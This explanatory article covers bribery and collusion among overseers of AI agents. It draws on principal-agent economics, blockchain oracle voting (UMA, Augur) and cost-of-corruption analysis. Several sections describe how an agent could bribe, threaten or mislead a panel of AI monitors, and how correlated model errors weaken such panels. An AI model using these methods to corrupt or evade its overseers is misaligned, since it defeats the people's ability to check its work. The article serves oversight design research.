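# Bribery and collusion among the overseers of AI agents

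## Overseers, side payments and oracles

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages and spending money. An overseer is anyone, human or AI, whose report helps decide whether the agent's conduct is acceptable. Bribery occurs when the agent, or a person who profits from its actions, gives an overseer something of value in return for a false report. Collusion is broader and covers any secret cooperation that harms a third party, with or without a payment.

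Bribery and collusion among overseers are much older than AI. Economists have studied corrupt supervisors in factories and ministries since at least the 1980s. Blockchain developers faced a closely related problem around 2014, when they tried to pay strangers to report facts truthfully even when lying might earn them more.

People propose AI overseers mainly because agents produce more than people can read. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems deal with one another, and its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that safety methods will have to grow about as fast as the AI systems do. Many researchers have responded by having AI models watch other AI models. The foundation's research agenda, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, warns that oversight for single agents may not scale to large populations of them, and it asks for tools that detect collusion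 and incentives that prevent it. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a joint effort with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, supports this agenda and took applications until August 2026.

One reason to use several AI overseers is that a single model can be wrong. However, schemes in which AI systems check each other depend on those systems having different objectives, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* concludes that collusion undermines such schemes immediately. Some researchers expect developers to prevent collusion easily by restricting what the systems can say to each other or what data they train on, but very few studies had tested this as of early 2025.

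### The principal, the agent and the overseer

The French economist Jean Tirole set out the three-party economic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). A principal wants work done but cannot watch it. An agent does the work. An overseer between them (Tirole's word is supervisor) sees something the principal does not and reports on it. One of Tirole's examples is a manager, a foreman and a worker, and another is a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

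Problems arise when an overseer's report differs from what the overseer saw. In Tirole's workshop example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that parts arrive. An engineer takes a sample, counts the faulty parts and reports the number to the owner. If the owner could observe every payment inside the workshop, the owner could pay the engineer the same wage whatever the report, and the engineer would have no reason to lie. The owner could then set the worker's pay by the number of faulty parts, just as if the owner had done the sampling.

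Now suppose the worker and the engineer can deal in private, and a bad report would cost the worker $100. The engineer earns a fixed wage and loses nothing by writing a good report, so any side payment between zero and $100 leaves both better off. In Tirole's example, the report then becomes worthless and the owner might as well not hire an engineer. Tirole acknowledges that this case is extreme. The problem is less severe when the owner can observe something else that tracks quality, such as customer complaints, and tie the engineer's pay to it.

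Side payments are usually favours, because cash leaves evidence. Workers reward a lenient foreman by keeping the shop free of strikes. Defence contractors give jobs to the officials who dealt with them, and in some countries doctoral students do research for their advisers. Tirole points out that the principal may see such a favour and still be unable to prove collusion, since the contractor can always say that the official was talented.

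A panel replaces the single overseer with a group and combines their reports by a fixed rule, the simplest being a majority vote. Under that rule, a panel of three can be swayed by two false reports but not by one. An overseer is pivotal if changing their report alone would change the panel's decision. If two of the three vote yes, each yes voter is pivotal and the no voter is not. If all three vote yes, no one is pivotal.

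The economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters* that a group need not cost more to corrupt than one person, for committees of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. A voter who does not expect to be pivotal, because the others will settle the matter, has little to lose by voting the wrong way, and a briber can exploit that.

### What an oracle is and how it pays its voters

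A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and some blockchains also run programs that hold and pay out money. These programs cannot look up outside facts, because every computer must get the same result when it reruns them. Kota explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) that a request to an outside website may return different answers at different times. The programs cannot calculate such facts either, since, as the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin observed in *SchellingCoin* (2014), no algorithm contains the temperature in Berlin. An oracle is a system that supplies these facts to the programs. One use is in prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if some event happens. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets on blockchains, lists three kinds of oracle: a designated arbiter,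 a network of reporters whose figures a program combines, and a vote among participants who earn rewards for it. Of the three, the vote is the one that resembles a panel of overseers.

The program needs these voters because it doesn't have the right answer, so it can't check their votes against it. A Schelling game instead pays each voter for agreeing with the others. It is named after Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. Buterin illustrates it with two prisoners in separate rooms who go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people pick 100000, because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to think so too. In a vote about facts, the truth is supposed to stand out in the same way. In Buterin's version for a price feed, voters first submit their answers in scrambled form, so that nobody can copy, and then reveal them. The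 program sorts the answers and pays everyone whose answer falls in the middle half. Police do something similar when they question suspects separately, since it is easier for the suspects to match each other by telling the truth than by telling a specific lie.

The oracle UMA, which settles disputed questions on the prediction market Polymarket, works on this principle. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody objects in time, the answer stands. According to UMA's documentation, 99.8% of requests end this way. If someone does object, people who have deposited UMA's own tokens vote on the question. They vote in secret for 24 hours, then reveal their votes over the next 24, and an answer needs at least 65% of the deposited tokens to win. Those who voted against the majority, or did not vote, lose some of their deposit to those who voted with it, a penalty blockchain developers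 call slashing. UMA's penalty uses disagreement with the majority as a proxy for error, because the procedure has no separate check on whether the winning answer is true.

Oracles are a useful comparison for AI oversight because their failures are public, and researchers can check the ledger to see who voted for what and how much money was at stake. Polymarket also publishes data on its markets, including whether anyone disputed the answer. Using that data, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that users had disputed 558 of 140,582 events, and that the disputed events had about $972 million in trading volume.

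A ledger does not record voters' motives, however. In one market, with more than $200 million in trading, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. UMA's voters decided on "No". Traders accused the system of being centralized and subjective, and a UMA co-founder rejected claims of manipulation. A complete record of the votes was not enough to determine whether the answer was wrong, let alone corrupt.

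That caution applies to a result from Wen and colleagues that looks encouraging for AI overseers. They gave five AI models web search and asked them to decide 259 disputed markets using only information from before the vote. The best model agreed with UMA's final answer 89.58% of the time. This agreement rate measures accuracy only to the extent that UMA's voters were right.

### Equilibrium, dominance and commitment

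Analyses of bribed votes use three terms from game theory, which one small example can illustrate. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) uses a simple Schelling game in which voters who match the majority get a fixed reward and the others get nothing. In this example, the reward is $10, the true answer is No, and the panel is large enough that one vote does not change the result. The last row adds the simplest kind of bribe, $12 for a Yes vote whatever the outcome.

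| One voter's choice | Most others vote No | Most others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote No (true) | $10 | $0 |
| Vote Yes (false) | $0 | $10 |
| Vote Yes, with the $12 bribe | $12 | $22 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Without the bribe, everyone voting No is an equilibrium, since a lone Yes voter gives up $10 for nothing. Everyone voting Yes is also an equilibrium and pays the same, so the rewards alone do not favour the truth. Voters favour the truth because they expect each other to, and those expectations can change.

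A dominant strategy is a choice that does best whatever the other players do. Voters in the unbribed game have none, because each wants to vote the same way as the others. The $12 offer creates one, because Yes now pays more than No in both columns ($12 against $10, and $22 against nothing). A voter who cares only about money will therefore vote Yes, whatever they expect the others to do.

This assumes that the voter believes the offer. Once the votes are in, the briber has the result and would rather keep the money, and a voter who foresees this will ignore the promise. The briber therefore needs a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that its maker either cannot break or would be worse off breaking than carrying out. Buterin mentions making one through a blockchain program that pays automatically, a reputation at stake, or a trusted third party who holds the money.

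Commitment devices have honest uses, and AI researchers are trying to build them. In its 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences asks for ways for AI agents to make credible commitments to each other without an outside enforcer, since agents with different owners will need to make agreements. A method that works for ordinary contracts would probably work for side payments too, because an agent that can bind itself to pay for a delivery can presumably bind itself to pay for a vote.

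### Four sources of false reports

Apart from honest mistakes, a panel can go wrong because of a bribe, a threat, an overseer's own stake in the outcome, or collusion among overseers without payment. All four produce the same false report, but only the first is bribery.

An overseer who turns down a bribe is no worse off than before, but one who defies a threat may be harmed. Colombian drug cartels used to ask new judges "plata o plomo?" (silver or lead), meaning take the money or take a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) traces the distinction back to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote a chapter comparing bribery with terrorism, and criticizes modern economics for letting it blur. Someone who bribes an official pays when the official gives in, whereas someone who threatens has to act only when the official refuses. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded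 that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two city mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned. Lawsuits and smear campaigns work in the same way, with less violence. Threats also influence people whom money would not: in the model in *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), honest and able officials can end up choosing bad policies.

An overseer with a stake in the outcome has a reason to misreport even if nobody offers a bribe. Buterin anticipated this problem in votes on prices and called it micro-cheating. If many voters hold contracts that pay more when the reported price is higher, each can raise their answer slightly and still land in the middle half that earns the reward. Others expect this and raise their own answers to stay in the middle half, so the belief that people cheat is enough to make them do it. Buterin suggested rounding the price coarsely or choosing voters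 with opposing interests. Concentrated voting power makes the problem worse. *SoK* puts the five largest wallets' share of UMA votes at 45.6%, and the thirteen largest hold more than the 65% needed to decide a question. If the owners of those wallets also bet on the markets they judge, they can decide those markets in their own favor.

Overseers can also back a false answer without being paid or having a stake in it, because they are rewarded for matching the majority. Buterin reasoned that if someone with 49% of the votes announces a false answer in advance, the rest may follow for fear of ending up on the losing side. *SoK* describes the same fear among UMA voters when large holders visibly back a wrong answer early, and cites a Polymarket question about a Ukrainian mineral deal. Lawyers and economists would call this tacit collusion if the voters never communicated, and explicit collusion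 if they did. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says this distinction may not hold for AI systems, because two models can coordinate through a common cause, such as similar training, without exchanging any recognisable message.

A panel of AI models can appear to be colluding when its members are only making the same honest mistakes. If three overseers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. Kota had three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, decide 1,189 prediction-market questions with known answers, and found correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. The best single model was right on 82.42% of the questions, and the best voting scheme, which weighted votes by confidence, was right on 83.43%. When the models read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers, accuracy fell to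 about 76%, below any of the three alone. Kota's explanation is that confidently wrong models talked the others out of correct answers.

Those three models were modest even when Kota ran the test. Stronger ones would surely get more questions right, but they probably would not make a more independent panel. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the overlap especially high among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Larger deposits can make a bribe more expensive, but they do not prevent errors that all three models share.

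## Comparing the cost of corruption with the profit from it

Whether a panel is worth corrupting depends on two amounts. The cost of corruption is the least an attacker must lose to make the panel give a false report, and the profit from corruption is the most an attacker can gain from that report. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, consider a blockchain safe if

cost of corruption > profit from corruption.

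The same test works for an oracle or any other panel. It compares the lowest possible cost of corruption with the highest possible profit, because attackers can choose the cheapest method and wait for the most profitable moment.

### A panel of five

Suppose five overseers decide by majority whether to accept an AI agent's work. Each would lose 20 by lying, and the agent gains 100 if they accept work they should have rejected. If the overseers care only about money, each will lie for anything over 20. The agent needs three false reports, so it can bribe a majority for a little over 60 and profit by nearly 40.

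The result changes with the overseers' losses and the agent's gain:

| Each overseer's loss from lying | Cost of three bribes | Agent gains 50 | Agent gains 100 | Agent gains 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | fails | fails | fails |
| 20 | 60 | safe | fails | fails |
| 30 | 90 | safe | fails | fails |
| 40 | 120 | safe | safe | fails |

If an agent gains 100 by bribing three of five overseers, the bribes cost more than the gain when each overseer stands to lose more than 33.3. An average loss above 33.3 is not enough, because the agent will approach the three with the least to lose. If the five losses are 5, 5, 5, 100 and 100, the average is 43, but the agent can buy the decision for 15.

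The expected loss also depends on how often liars are caught. In another *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security), Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) study markets in which AI agents hire each other and further agents judge the work. If an attacker needs t false approvals, and each false approver loses a deposit b with probability q, the attack costs at least tqb on average. Deterring an attacker who would gain g therefore requires a deposit above g/(tq). In the panel of five, deposits would have to exceed 33.3 if false approvers were always penalized, and 66.7 if they were penalized half the time. Sun and colleagues add that when the quality of work is a matter of judgment, there may be no evidence to justify penalizing anyone, in which case q could be zero.

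The gain from a bribe has to include everything the false report makes possible. If one report clears the agent for four jobs worth 30 each, the gain is 120. Bribing a panel that costs 60 would lose money if the report cleared only one of those jobs, but it is profitable when the report clears all four.

### UMA's three steps

UMA designed its oracle to keep the cost of corrupting it above the profit from doing so. Its documentation states that anyone can corrupt an oracle for a price, and describes three steps for keeping that price high enough.

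The first step is to measure the cost. Someone who buys 51% of the voting tokens controls the result, and UMA takes the price of that 51% as the cost of corruption. (The 65% rule described earlier would raise the share.)

The second step is to measure the profit. Each program that relies on the oracle calculates the most an attacker could take from it by dictating the answers, and UMA adds up these amounts. UMA uses the total because an attacker with a majority of the votes could falsify every answer.

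In the third step, UMA adjusts the fees that the programs pay to the oracle. The foundation behind UMA uses these fees to buy and destroy UMA tokens. This makes the remaining tokens scarcer, which should raise their price and so the cost of corruption. The fees also leave slightly less money in the programs for an attacker to take. Fees should rise as the profit from corruption approaches the cost. According to the documentation, token holders monitor both amounts and set the fees by hand.

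UMA concludes that the tokens taking part in votes must be worth more than twice the total profit at risk. If an attacker could take $10 million, then 51% of those tokens must cost more than $10 million, so all of them together must be worth more than about $19.6 million. UMA rounds this to double. Tokens whose owners never vote don't count, since the attacker only needs a majority of the votes cast.

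Fees may not be able to support such a price. Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, calculated the fee a betting platform would need, assuming that a token becomes worthless once its owner has used it to lie. Suppose bettors stake an amount I on each vote and pay a fraction x of it as a fee, and the oracle holds n votes a year. Token holders then earn nxI a year. If investors demand a yearly return of Y, they will pay nxI/Y for all the tokens. For lying to be unprofitable, half of that must exceed I, so x must be greater than 2Y/n. With one vote a month and a 30% return, bettors would have to pay more than 5% of every bet. With one vote a week and a 25% return, slightly under 1% would be enough. The platform can set x and has some control over n, but investors decide Y, and bettors may refuse to pay the fee.

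CoinGecko, which tracks token prices, valued the UMA tokens in circulation at $24.4 million in May 2026. By UMA's own rule, the total profit at risk would therefore have to stay below about $12 million, even if every token holder voted. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, written by a company that proposes a rival design, cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that UMA votes settled about $1 billion in Polymarket contracts in April 2026. An attacker could gain only part of that, because the total covers a whole month and they would profit only on contracts they bought before forcing the false answer. But even 2% of it would be $20 million, which is well above the $12 million limit.

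### The corruption-analysis model

Deb and colleagues call this way of assessing security the corruption-analysis model. They apply it to blockchains in which members, called validators, put up deposits and vote on which transactions to record. The analyst works out the minimum cost of a successful attack and the maximum profit from one, whether the attacker is one validator, a group acting together, or an outsider who pays them. Costs include bribes and penalties. Profits include rewards from the system itself, money taken from programs that run on it, and winnings from side bets, such as a bet that the blockchain's own currency will fall when news of the attack gets out.

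Deb and colleagues prefer this model to two older ones. The Byzantine model, standard in computer science, assumes that at most a fixed fraction of members may misbehave in any way, while the rest follow the rules. For a panel of five that decides by majority, the analyst would assume at most two bad overseers and show that the panel still gets the right answer. But this ignores money, and in the example above a payment of about 60 is enough to corrupt a third overseer. Deb and colleagues also doubt that the rest follow the rules, because most validators on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, run a modified version of the standard software to earn more.

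The other older model assumes that everyone is self-interested and checks whether following the rules is an equilibrium. It accounts for money but not for outsiders who can change the payoffs. In the Schelling game described earlier, honest voting was an equilibrium until someone offered $12 for a false vote. The model also assumes that each validator decides alone, so it misses cartels and cases where one company quietly runs many of the validators.

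Deb and colleagues acknowledge that the corruption-analysis model does not account for attackers who are willing to lose money. They therefore propose a stronger standard, under which no honest user loses anything, and an insurance scheme to meet it.

The answer also depends heavily on how the analyst estimates the profit. In June 2023, Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets, and validators had deposited about $33 billion. An attack would need a third of the deposits, or $11 billion. The profit would far exceed that cost if the attacker could take everything, but validators check every transaction, and users would reject a record that handed the attacker other people's money. Deb and colleagues argue that the real danger is double spending. The attacker sends currency to an exchange, withdraws dollars, and then gets the validators to approve a competing record that leaves out the first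 payment. The profit is then limited to payments that trigger something irreversible outside the blockchain before users can agree on which record came first. Exchanges can reduce it further by waiting before they hand over the dollars.

### Money spent and money lost

UMA measures the cost of corruption by the price of the tokens an attacker would have to buy. But the attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, so they lose the difference between the purchase price and the sale price. They lose the full purchase price only if the tokens become worthless.

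Williams and Peterson build this into their version of the inequality:

I < ½ (p − p′) T

I is the total that reporters could gain from a false answer, including any side bets. T is the number of tokens, p is the price of a token in good standing, and p′ is the price of a token whose owner has lied. p′ should be lower than p because people who ask the oracle later questions stop paying fees to owners whose tokens supported a false answer. The formula includes a factor of one half because the owners of at least half the tokens must lie or abstain for the false answer to win. For example, if there are a million tokens, each worth $10 before its owner lies and $4 after, buying half of them costs $5 million, but the attacker loses only $3 million. An attack that brings in $4 million is therefore profitable.

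*ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a proposal from February 2026, describes an oracle whose voters deposit ether, Ethereum's currency. It estimates that an attacker would need about $52 million in deposits to take $5 million from a $10 million market, and would lose $8 million if the attack failed. One reader replied, "This isn't a cost, this is a capital lockup," because a successful attacker gets the whole deposit back. The attacker gives up only the use of $52 million for 28 days, which is worth about $200,000 at 5% a year. There is also little risk of losing the $8 million, because attackers can work out beforehand whether they have a majority. The reader also noticed that the penalties would add as much as $17 million to the attacker's gain, since honest voters would end up in the minority and forfeit part of their deposits to the winners. The author conceded these points and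 considered sending the forfeited deposits to a common treasury.

The oracle project Augur has tried to make it harder for an attacker to recover the money spent on tokens. According to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, Augur's new design auctions newly issued tokens after a dispute splits the system, so an attacker has to buy a dominant share twice. Augur estimates that an attack would cost about 134% of the value of all its tokens, up from 92%.

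Buying tokens is not always necessary, though, because a few wallets already hold most of the votes. Citing the *Journal*'s investigation, Gensyn also reports that in more than 300 disputes over a year, at least one voter held a position in the market they were judging. A false vote costs such voters whatever value their existing tokens lose as a result.

An attacker who bribes voters may not bear even that cost. A crash in the token's price hurts all holders, including those who refused the bribe, so a voter who expects the attack to succeed has no reason to turn the money down, as Deb and colleagues point out. UMA's *Known Issues* concedes that bribes could cost far less than buying tokens, and a bribe that depends on the vote's result can bring the cost close to zero.

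### Profits that nobody can add up

UMA's second step works only if every program that relies on the oracle reports how much an attacker could take from it. But the oracle's answers are public, and anyone can write a contract that pays out according to them without telling UMA, which UMA calls parasitic usage. These unreported contracts make the calculated profit too low, so the system may appear to pass the test when it actually fails.

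Augur's designers were more pessimistic about it. *Augur* (2015) points out that there can be any number of such bets, of any size, including private ones that never appear on a blockchain. It concludes that no one can be certain that a public oracle is secure against attackers seeking profit. Williams and Peterson conjecture that the problem has no solution for any public oracle, even one run by a single company. Outside bettors also pay the oracle no fees, so they add to the profit from corruption without adding to its cost. If lower prices elsewhere draw customers away, the oracle earns less, its tokens lose value, and the cost of corruption falls.

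One response is to allow a margin. The amount of money held in Augur's own markets is public. If an attacker could take only that, and if lying made half of the tokens worthless, the tokens would have to be worth twice that amount. *Augur* assumes that outside bets add another 50%, which raises the requirement to three times. It then sets a target of five times, mainly to absorb sudden surges in betting, such as during a popular sporting event. A program adjusts the fees every week, between 0.01% and 33.3%, to steer towards this target. At five times, the system would pass the test until outside bets reached one and a half times the size of Augur's own markets, though no one would know if they did.

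UMA has considered making its answers harder for outsiders to use. In its example, Alice and Bob have a contract worth $100, and the correct answer gives them $50 each. A friend of Alice secretly adds $50 for her. The voters can verify this, and they announce payouts of $100 to Alice and $50 to Bob. These payouts settle the contract correctly, but an outsider who tries to infer the answer from them will get it wrong. UMA warns that the checks are expensive and that someone could use them to overload the voting system.

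A panel that oversees AI agents could have the same problem. If insurers or other customers began to rely on its reports, a false approval would be worth more than the panel's operators had planned for.

### What passing the test proves

The inequality is better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. If a known attack costs 60 and brings in 100, it pays, provided the assumptions are right, and a cheaper attack would only be more profitable. But if bribing three overseers costs 120 and brings in 100, this shows only that this attack does not pay, and the panel is safe only if no other attack does.

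Bribery may not be the cheapest way to corrupt overseers, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. The voting rule can also allow a cheaper attack than the one its designers had in mind. Gensyn considers an oracle in which an AI model answers first and voters can overturn its answer. If overturning an answer takes 95% of the votes, an attacker needs 95% to replace a correct answer with a false one. But when the model has made a mistake that suits the attacker, a little over 5% is enough to block a correction.

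The most important alternative to bribing AI overseers is probably misleading them. Sun and colleagues compare the cost of buying votes with the cost of causing the overseers to make the same mistake, and show that the cost of corruption cannot exceed the lower of the two, however large the deposits. Suppose that a misleading document costs 5 to prepare and fools a majority of the panel half the time. A successful attack then costs 10 on average, whether the overseers have deposited 20 each or 20,000. The formula does not cover attacks that combine the two methods, such as misleading two overseers and bribing a third.

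Models also share mistakes without an attacker's help, as Kota's panel did. Sun and colleagues had AI models judge 120 answers that people had already rated, 72 of which fell below the standard for approval. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, wrongly approved 19 of those 72. When the researchers also required approval from a second small model, Gemma 4 E4B, 17 of the 19 still got through. Gemma returned no usable vote on the other two, so it voted against none of the 19.

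A low rate of disputes does not prove that corruption is unprofitable. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) takes its oracle's low rate as a sign that honesty is the most profitable strategy. But most requests may have been easy, or too small to be worth attacking, and a false answer that nobody challenged would have counted as a success.

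## What it takes to keep one overseer honest

The table for the panel of five listed each overseer's loss from lying, but someone has to create that loss, usually by paying overseers in a way that makes honesty worth more than a bribe. Economists have mostly studied how to do this with a single overseer, the simplest case.

### Paying for evidence

In 1986 Tirole published a new version of the three-party model, and much of the later research builds on it. As Mookherjee explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009), the agent in this version knows whether conditions are good or bad, but the principal does not. The overseer sometimes finds proof of the conditions and sometimes finds nothing. The overseer can hide proof but cannot fabricate it.

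In a simplified example, a hard job takes effort worth 50 to the agent, and an easy one takes effort worth 18. A principal who cannot tell them apart has to pay 50 for either, because the agent would otherwise turn down the hard jobs. When the job is easy, the agent keeps a surplus of 32. Proof that the job was easy would eliminate this surplus, so the agent would pay an overseer up to 32 to hide it. An overseer on a fixed salary loses nothing by hiding the proof and will accept any offer.

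The principal can respond by paying the overseer 32 for proof that a job was easy. The agent then cannot outbid the principal, so the contract is collusion-proof, meaning that no side deal would make both the overseer and the agent better off. Tirole showed that a principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts, because the principal can replace any contract that would lead to a bribe with one that openly gives everyone the same payoffs.

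The 32 now goes to the overseer instead of the agent, but the principal still gains because it can lower the overseer's salary. If the overseer finds proof of an easy job one time in four, the reward is worth 8 on average, so the principal can cut the salary by 8 and still find someone to take the position. Collusion then costs the principal nothing, provided the overseer cares only about average income. Most people dislike such a gamble and want extra pay for accepting it. This extra pay is part of the cost of collusion even when nobody pays a bribe.

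The principal can also reduce the agent's surplus by asking for less work. If a hard job then costs the agent 32 and an easy one 8, the surplus falls from 32 to 24 and the overseer's reward can fall with it, but less work gets done. In the extreme case of an overseer who refuses any risk, the principal cannot offer rewards and so cannot leave the agent any surplus. Mookherjee notes that hiring such an overseer can still be worthwhile, because the overseer will willingly prove that a job was hard, which the agent also wants.

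Rewarding the engineer for evidence does not solve the problem in Tirole's earlier version of the workshop, where the engineer's report on faulty parts became worthless. Suppose the owner fines the worker $100 for a bad sample and gives the $100 to the engineer. Once the engineer has taken the sample, the two gain nothing together by lying about it, since the worker would save $100 and the engineer would lose $100. Before the work begins, however, they can agree that the engineer will hand the $100 back, and then the worker can be careless without losing any money. This early deal can change the number of faulty parts, which depends partly on the worker, whereas no deal can change whether a job is easy, because that is a matter of luck.

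### Evidence that an overseer can invent

Economists call evidence hard if an overseer can hide it but not forge it, and soft if the overseer can claim anything. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard evidence and a subjective assessment as an example of soft evidence. Rewards are riskier with soft evidence, because an overseer who earns 32 for calling a job easy may call every job easy.

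Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, study an overseer who has only an impression of the agent's costs. The agent knows both the true costs and the overseer's impression. Suppose the agent's costs are either low or high, with a gap of $2 per unit. A low-cost agent who claims high costs gains $2 on every unit, so the principal orders less from an agent who claims high costs if the overseer reports suspecting a lie. If the principal orders 60 units after such a report and 100 otherwise, the lying agent gains $120 with the report and $200 without it. The overseer's silence is therefore worth $80 to the agent.

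The overseer must therefore earn at least $80 for reporting a suspicion that turns out to be right. The principal can recover this money by charging the overseer when the suspicion is wrong. If suspicions are right two times out of three, a $160 charge balances the $80 reward. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that if the overseer does not mind risk, the principal does as well as if the suspicion had been public. If the overseer does mind, the principal has to compensate the overseer for the risk, as in Tirole's model.

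They also find that an overseer can know too much. An overseer who knows the agent's exact costs can work out the side deal that suits the pair best. The two then act like a single person, and the principal gains nothing from having hired the overseer. An overseer who knows nothing about the agent is equally useless. The most valuable overseer is well informed but still uncertain, because it is hard to design a side deal without knowing how much the agent stands to gain from it.

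### The wage that deters a bribed crime

Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, study a case with simpler arithmetic. An agent can commit a crime, and a truthful report leads to a costly prosecution. The overseer earns a wage w. With probability q the principal discovers a false report, perhaps through a random recheck or a tip, and dismisses the overseer. By then the evidence against the agent is gone. Lying therefore costs the overseer q times w on average, and an overseer who cares only about money will lie for anything above that. (The wage here means what the overseer would lose along with the job, so pay that they could easily earn elsewhere does not count.)

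Suppose the agent gains 40 from the crime and would lose 100 if prosecuted. If the overseer's wage is 80 and the chance of detection is one in four, a bribe of just over 20 is enough. The agent commits the crime, pays the bribe and keeps almost 20.

Without bribery, the principal could deter the crime at no extra cost. With bribery, the lowest fixed wage that deters it is

w = π / q,

where π is the agent's gain from the crime. In the example this is 40/0.25, or 160. A bribe then has to exceed 40, which is everything the agent gains.

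An overseer paid 160 can still be bribed. An agent who had already committed the crime would pay 41 to avoid losing 100, and the overseer would accept. The wage deters the crime because an agent who thinks ahead sees that it would not be profitable. To make the overseer refuse every bribe that a guilty agent might want to pay, the principal would need to offer a wage of 100/0.25, or 400.

Better detection can replace higher pay. If the principal discovers half of all false reports instead of a quarter, the wage can fall from 160 to 80. The principal can also pay a bonus for each report of a crime, which costs little when crime is rare. But Ortner and Chassang point out that a large bonus makes it profitable to accuse everyone, because the principal catches only some false accusations.

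### Secret wages

The fixed wage has to be high because the agent knows it and can offer a bribe just large enough to be accepted. Ortner and Chassang propose varying the wage and telling only the overseer what it is. Suppose 40% of overseers earn 160 and the rest earn nothing beyond ordinary pay. The agent then has to choose a bribe without knowing which wage its overseer earns.

| Agent's choice | If the overseer's wage is 0 (60%) | If the overseer's wage is 160 (40%) | Average |
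|---|---|---|---|
| Commit the crime, offer almost nothing | 40 | −60 | 0 |
| Commit the crime, offer just over 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit no crime | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The badly paid overseers accept a small bribe, but the well-paid ones refuse it and report the crime, which leaves the agent with 40 − 100 = −60. All the overseers accept a large bribe, but it uses up the gain. With either bribe, the agent does slightly worse than by staying honest. The average wage is 64 instead of 160, a saving of 60%.

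With two wage levels, the share saved is 1 − π/k, where k is the agent's loss from prosecution, so the saving exceeds half whenever that loss is more than twice what the crime brings in. Spreading wages over the whole range from 0 to π/q saves even more. In the cheapest scheme, the share of overseers who earn w or less is (k − π)/(k − qw). In the example, 60% would again earn nothing extra, another 15% would earn up to 80, and the rest would earn between 80 and 160. The average is about 37, less than a quarter of the fixed wage.

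Ortner and Chassang compare the well-paid overseers to undercover police. In an operation called Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. Contractors who know about such operations cannot tell whether an inspector will take a bribe. The arrests fit the model, in which agents who offer low bribes sometimes meet an overseer who refuses.

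Overseers may resent unequal pay for the same work, so the principal may do better to pay everyone equally and secretly check some overseers more often than others. The incentive to stay honest depends on the product of q and w, and extra checks do not harm an honest overseer. Pay can also depend on things the agent does not know, such as the overseer's years of service or past reports.

### When secrecy does not help

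The savings above assume that all overseers are equally willing to take a bribe if it pays. In reality, some have a conscience or fear disgrace more, and the agent cannot see this either. Ortner and Chassang model this reluctance as a private cost, which the bribe must cover on top of the expected loss of wages. They find that secret wages can then help or hurt, depending on how this cost varies among overseers.

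Suppose the agent offers a bribe of 60. With a fixed wage, every overseer expects to lose 20 by lying, so those with a private cost below 40 accept. With secret wages, half the overseers expect to lose nothing and accept if their private cost is below 60. The other half expect to lose 40 and accept if their private cost is below 20. The average expected loss is 20 in both schemes. The table compares two populations of overseers. In the scrupulous one, the share with a private cost below x is (x/100)², and in the unscrupulous one it is √(x/100).

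| Share of overseers who accept 60 | Fixed wage | Secret wages |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly scrupulous overseers | 16% | 20% |
| Mostly unscrupulous overseers | 63% | 61% |

Secret wages backfire with the scrupulous group, because cutting half of the wages loses more overseers than raising the other half wins back. A fixed wage is best if the curve that gives these shares is convex (getting steeper) everywhere between zero and the cost of prosecution, and varied wages are best if it is concave (getting flatter) there. For other curves, varied wages are best if the agent's best bribe under a fixed wage is at most half the cost of prosecution.

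A principal rarely knows the shape of this curve and can't learn it by counting reports of crime, because a fall in reports may mean less crime or more bribe-taking by overseers. Reports can also rise while crime falls. Ortner and Chassang cite research on India in the early 1990s, when more women entered local government and reports of crimes against women rose although the crimes became less common.

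They suggest comparing report rates within a single scheme. Suppose most overseers earn a middle wage and report 3% of crimes, while a few earn a low wage and report 2%, and a few earn a high wage and report 6%. Replacing two middle wages with one low and one high would raise those two overseers' average report rate from 3% to 4% if agents kept behaving as before. Ortner and Chassang prove that a change of this kind reduces crime, but the result holds only for small changes. It could also fail if overseers found the scheme so unfair that they became more willing to take bribes.

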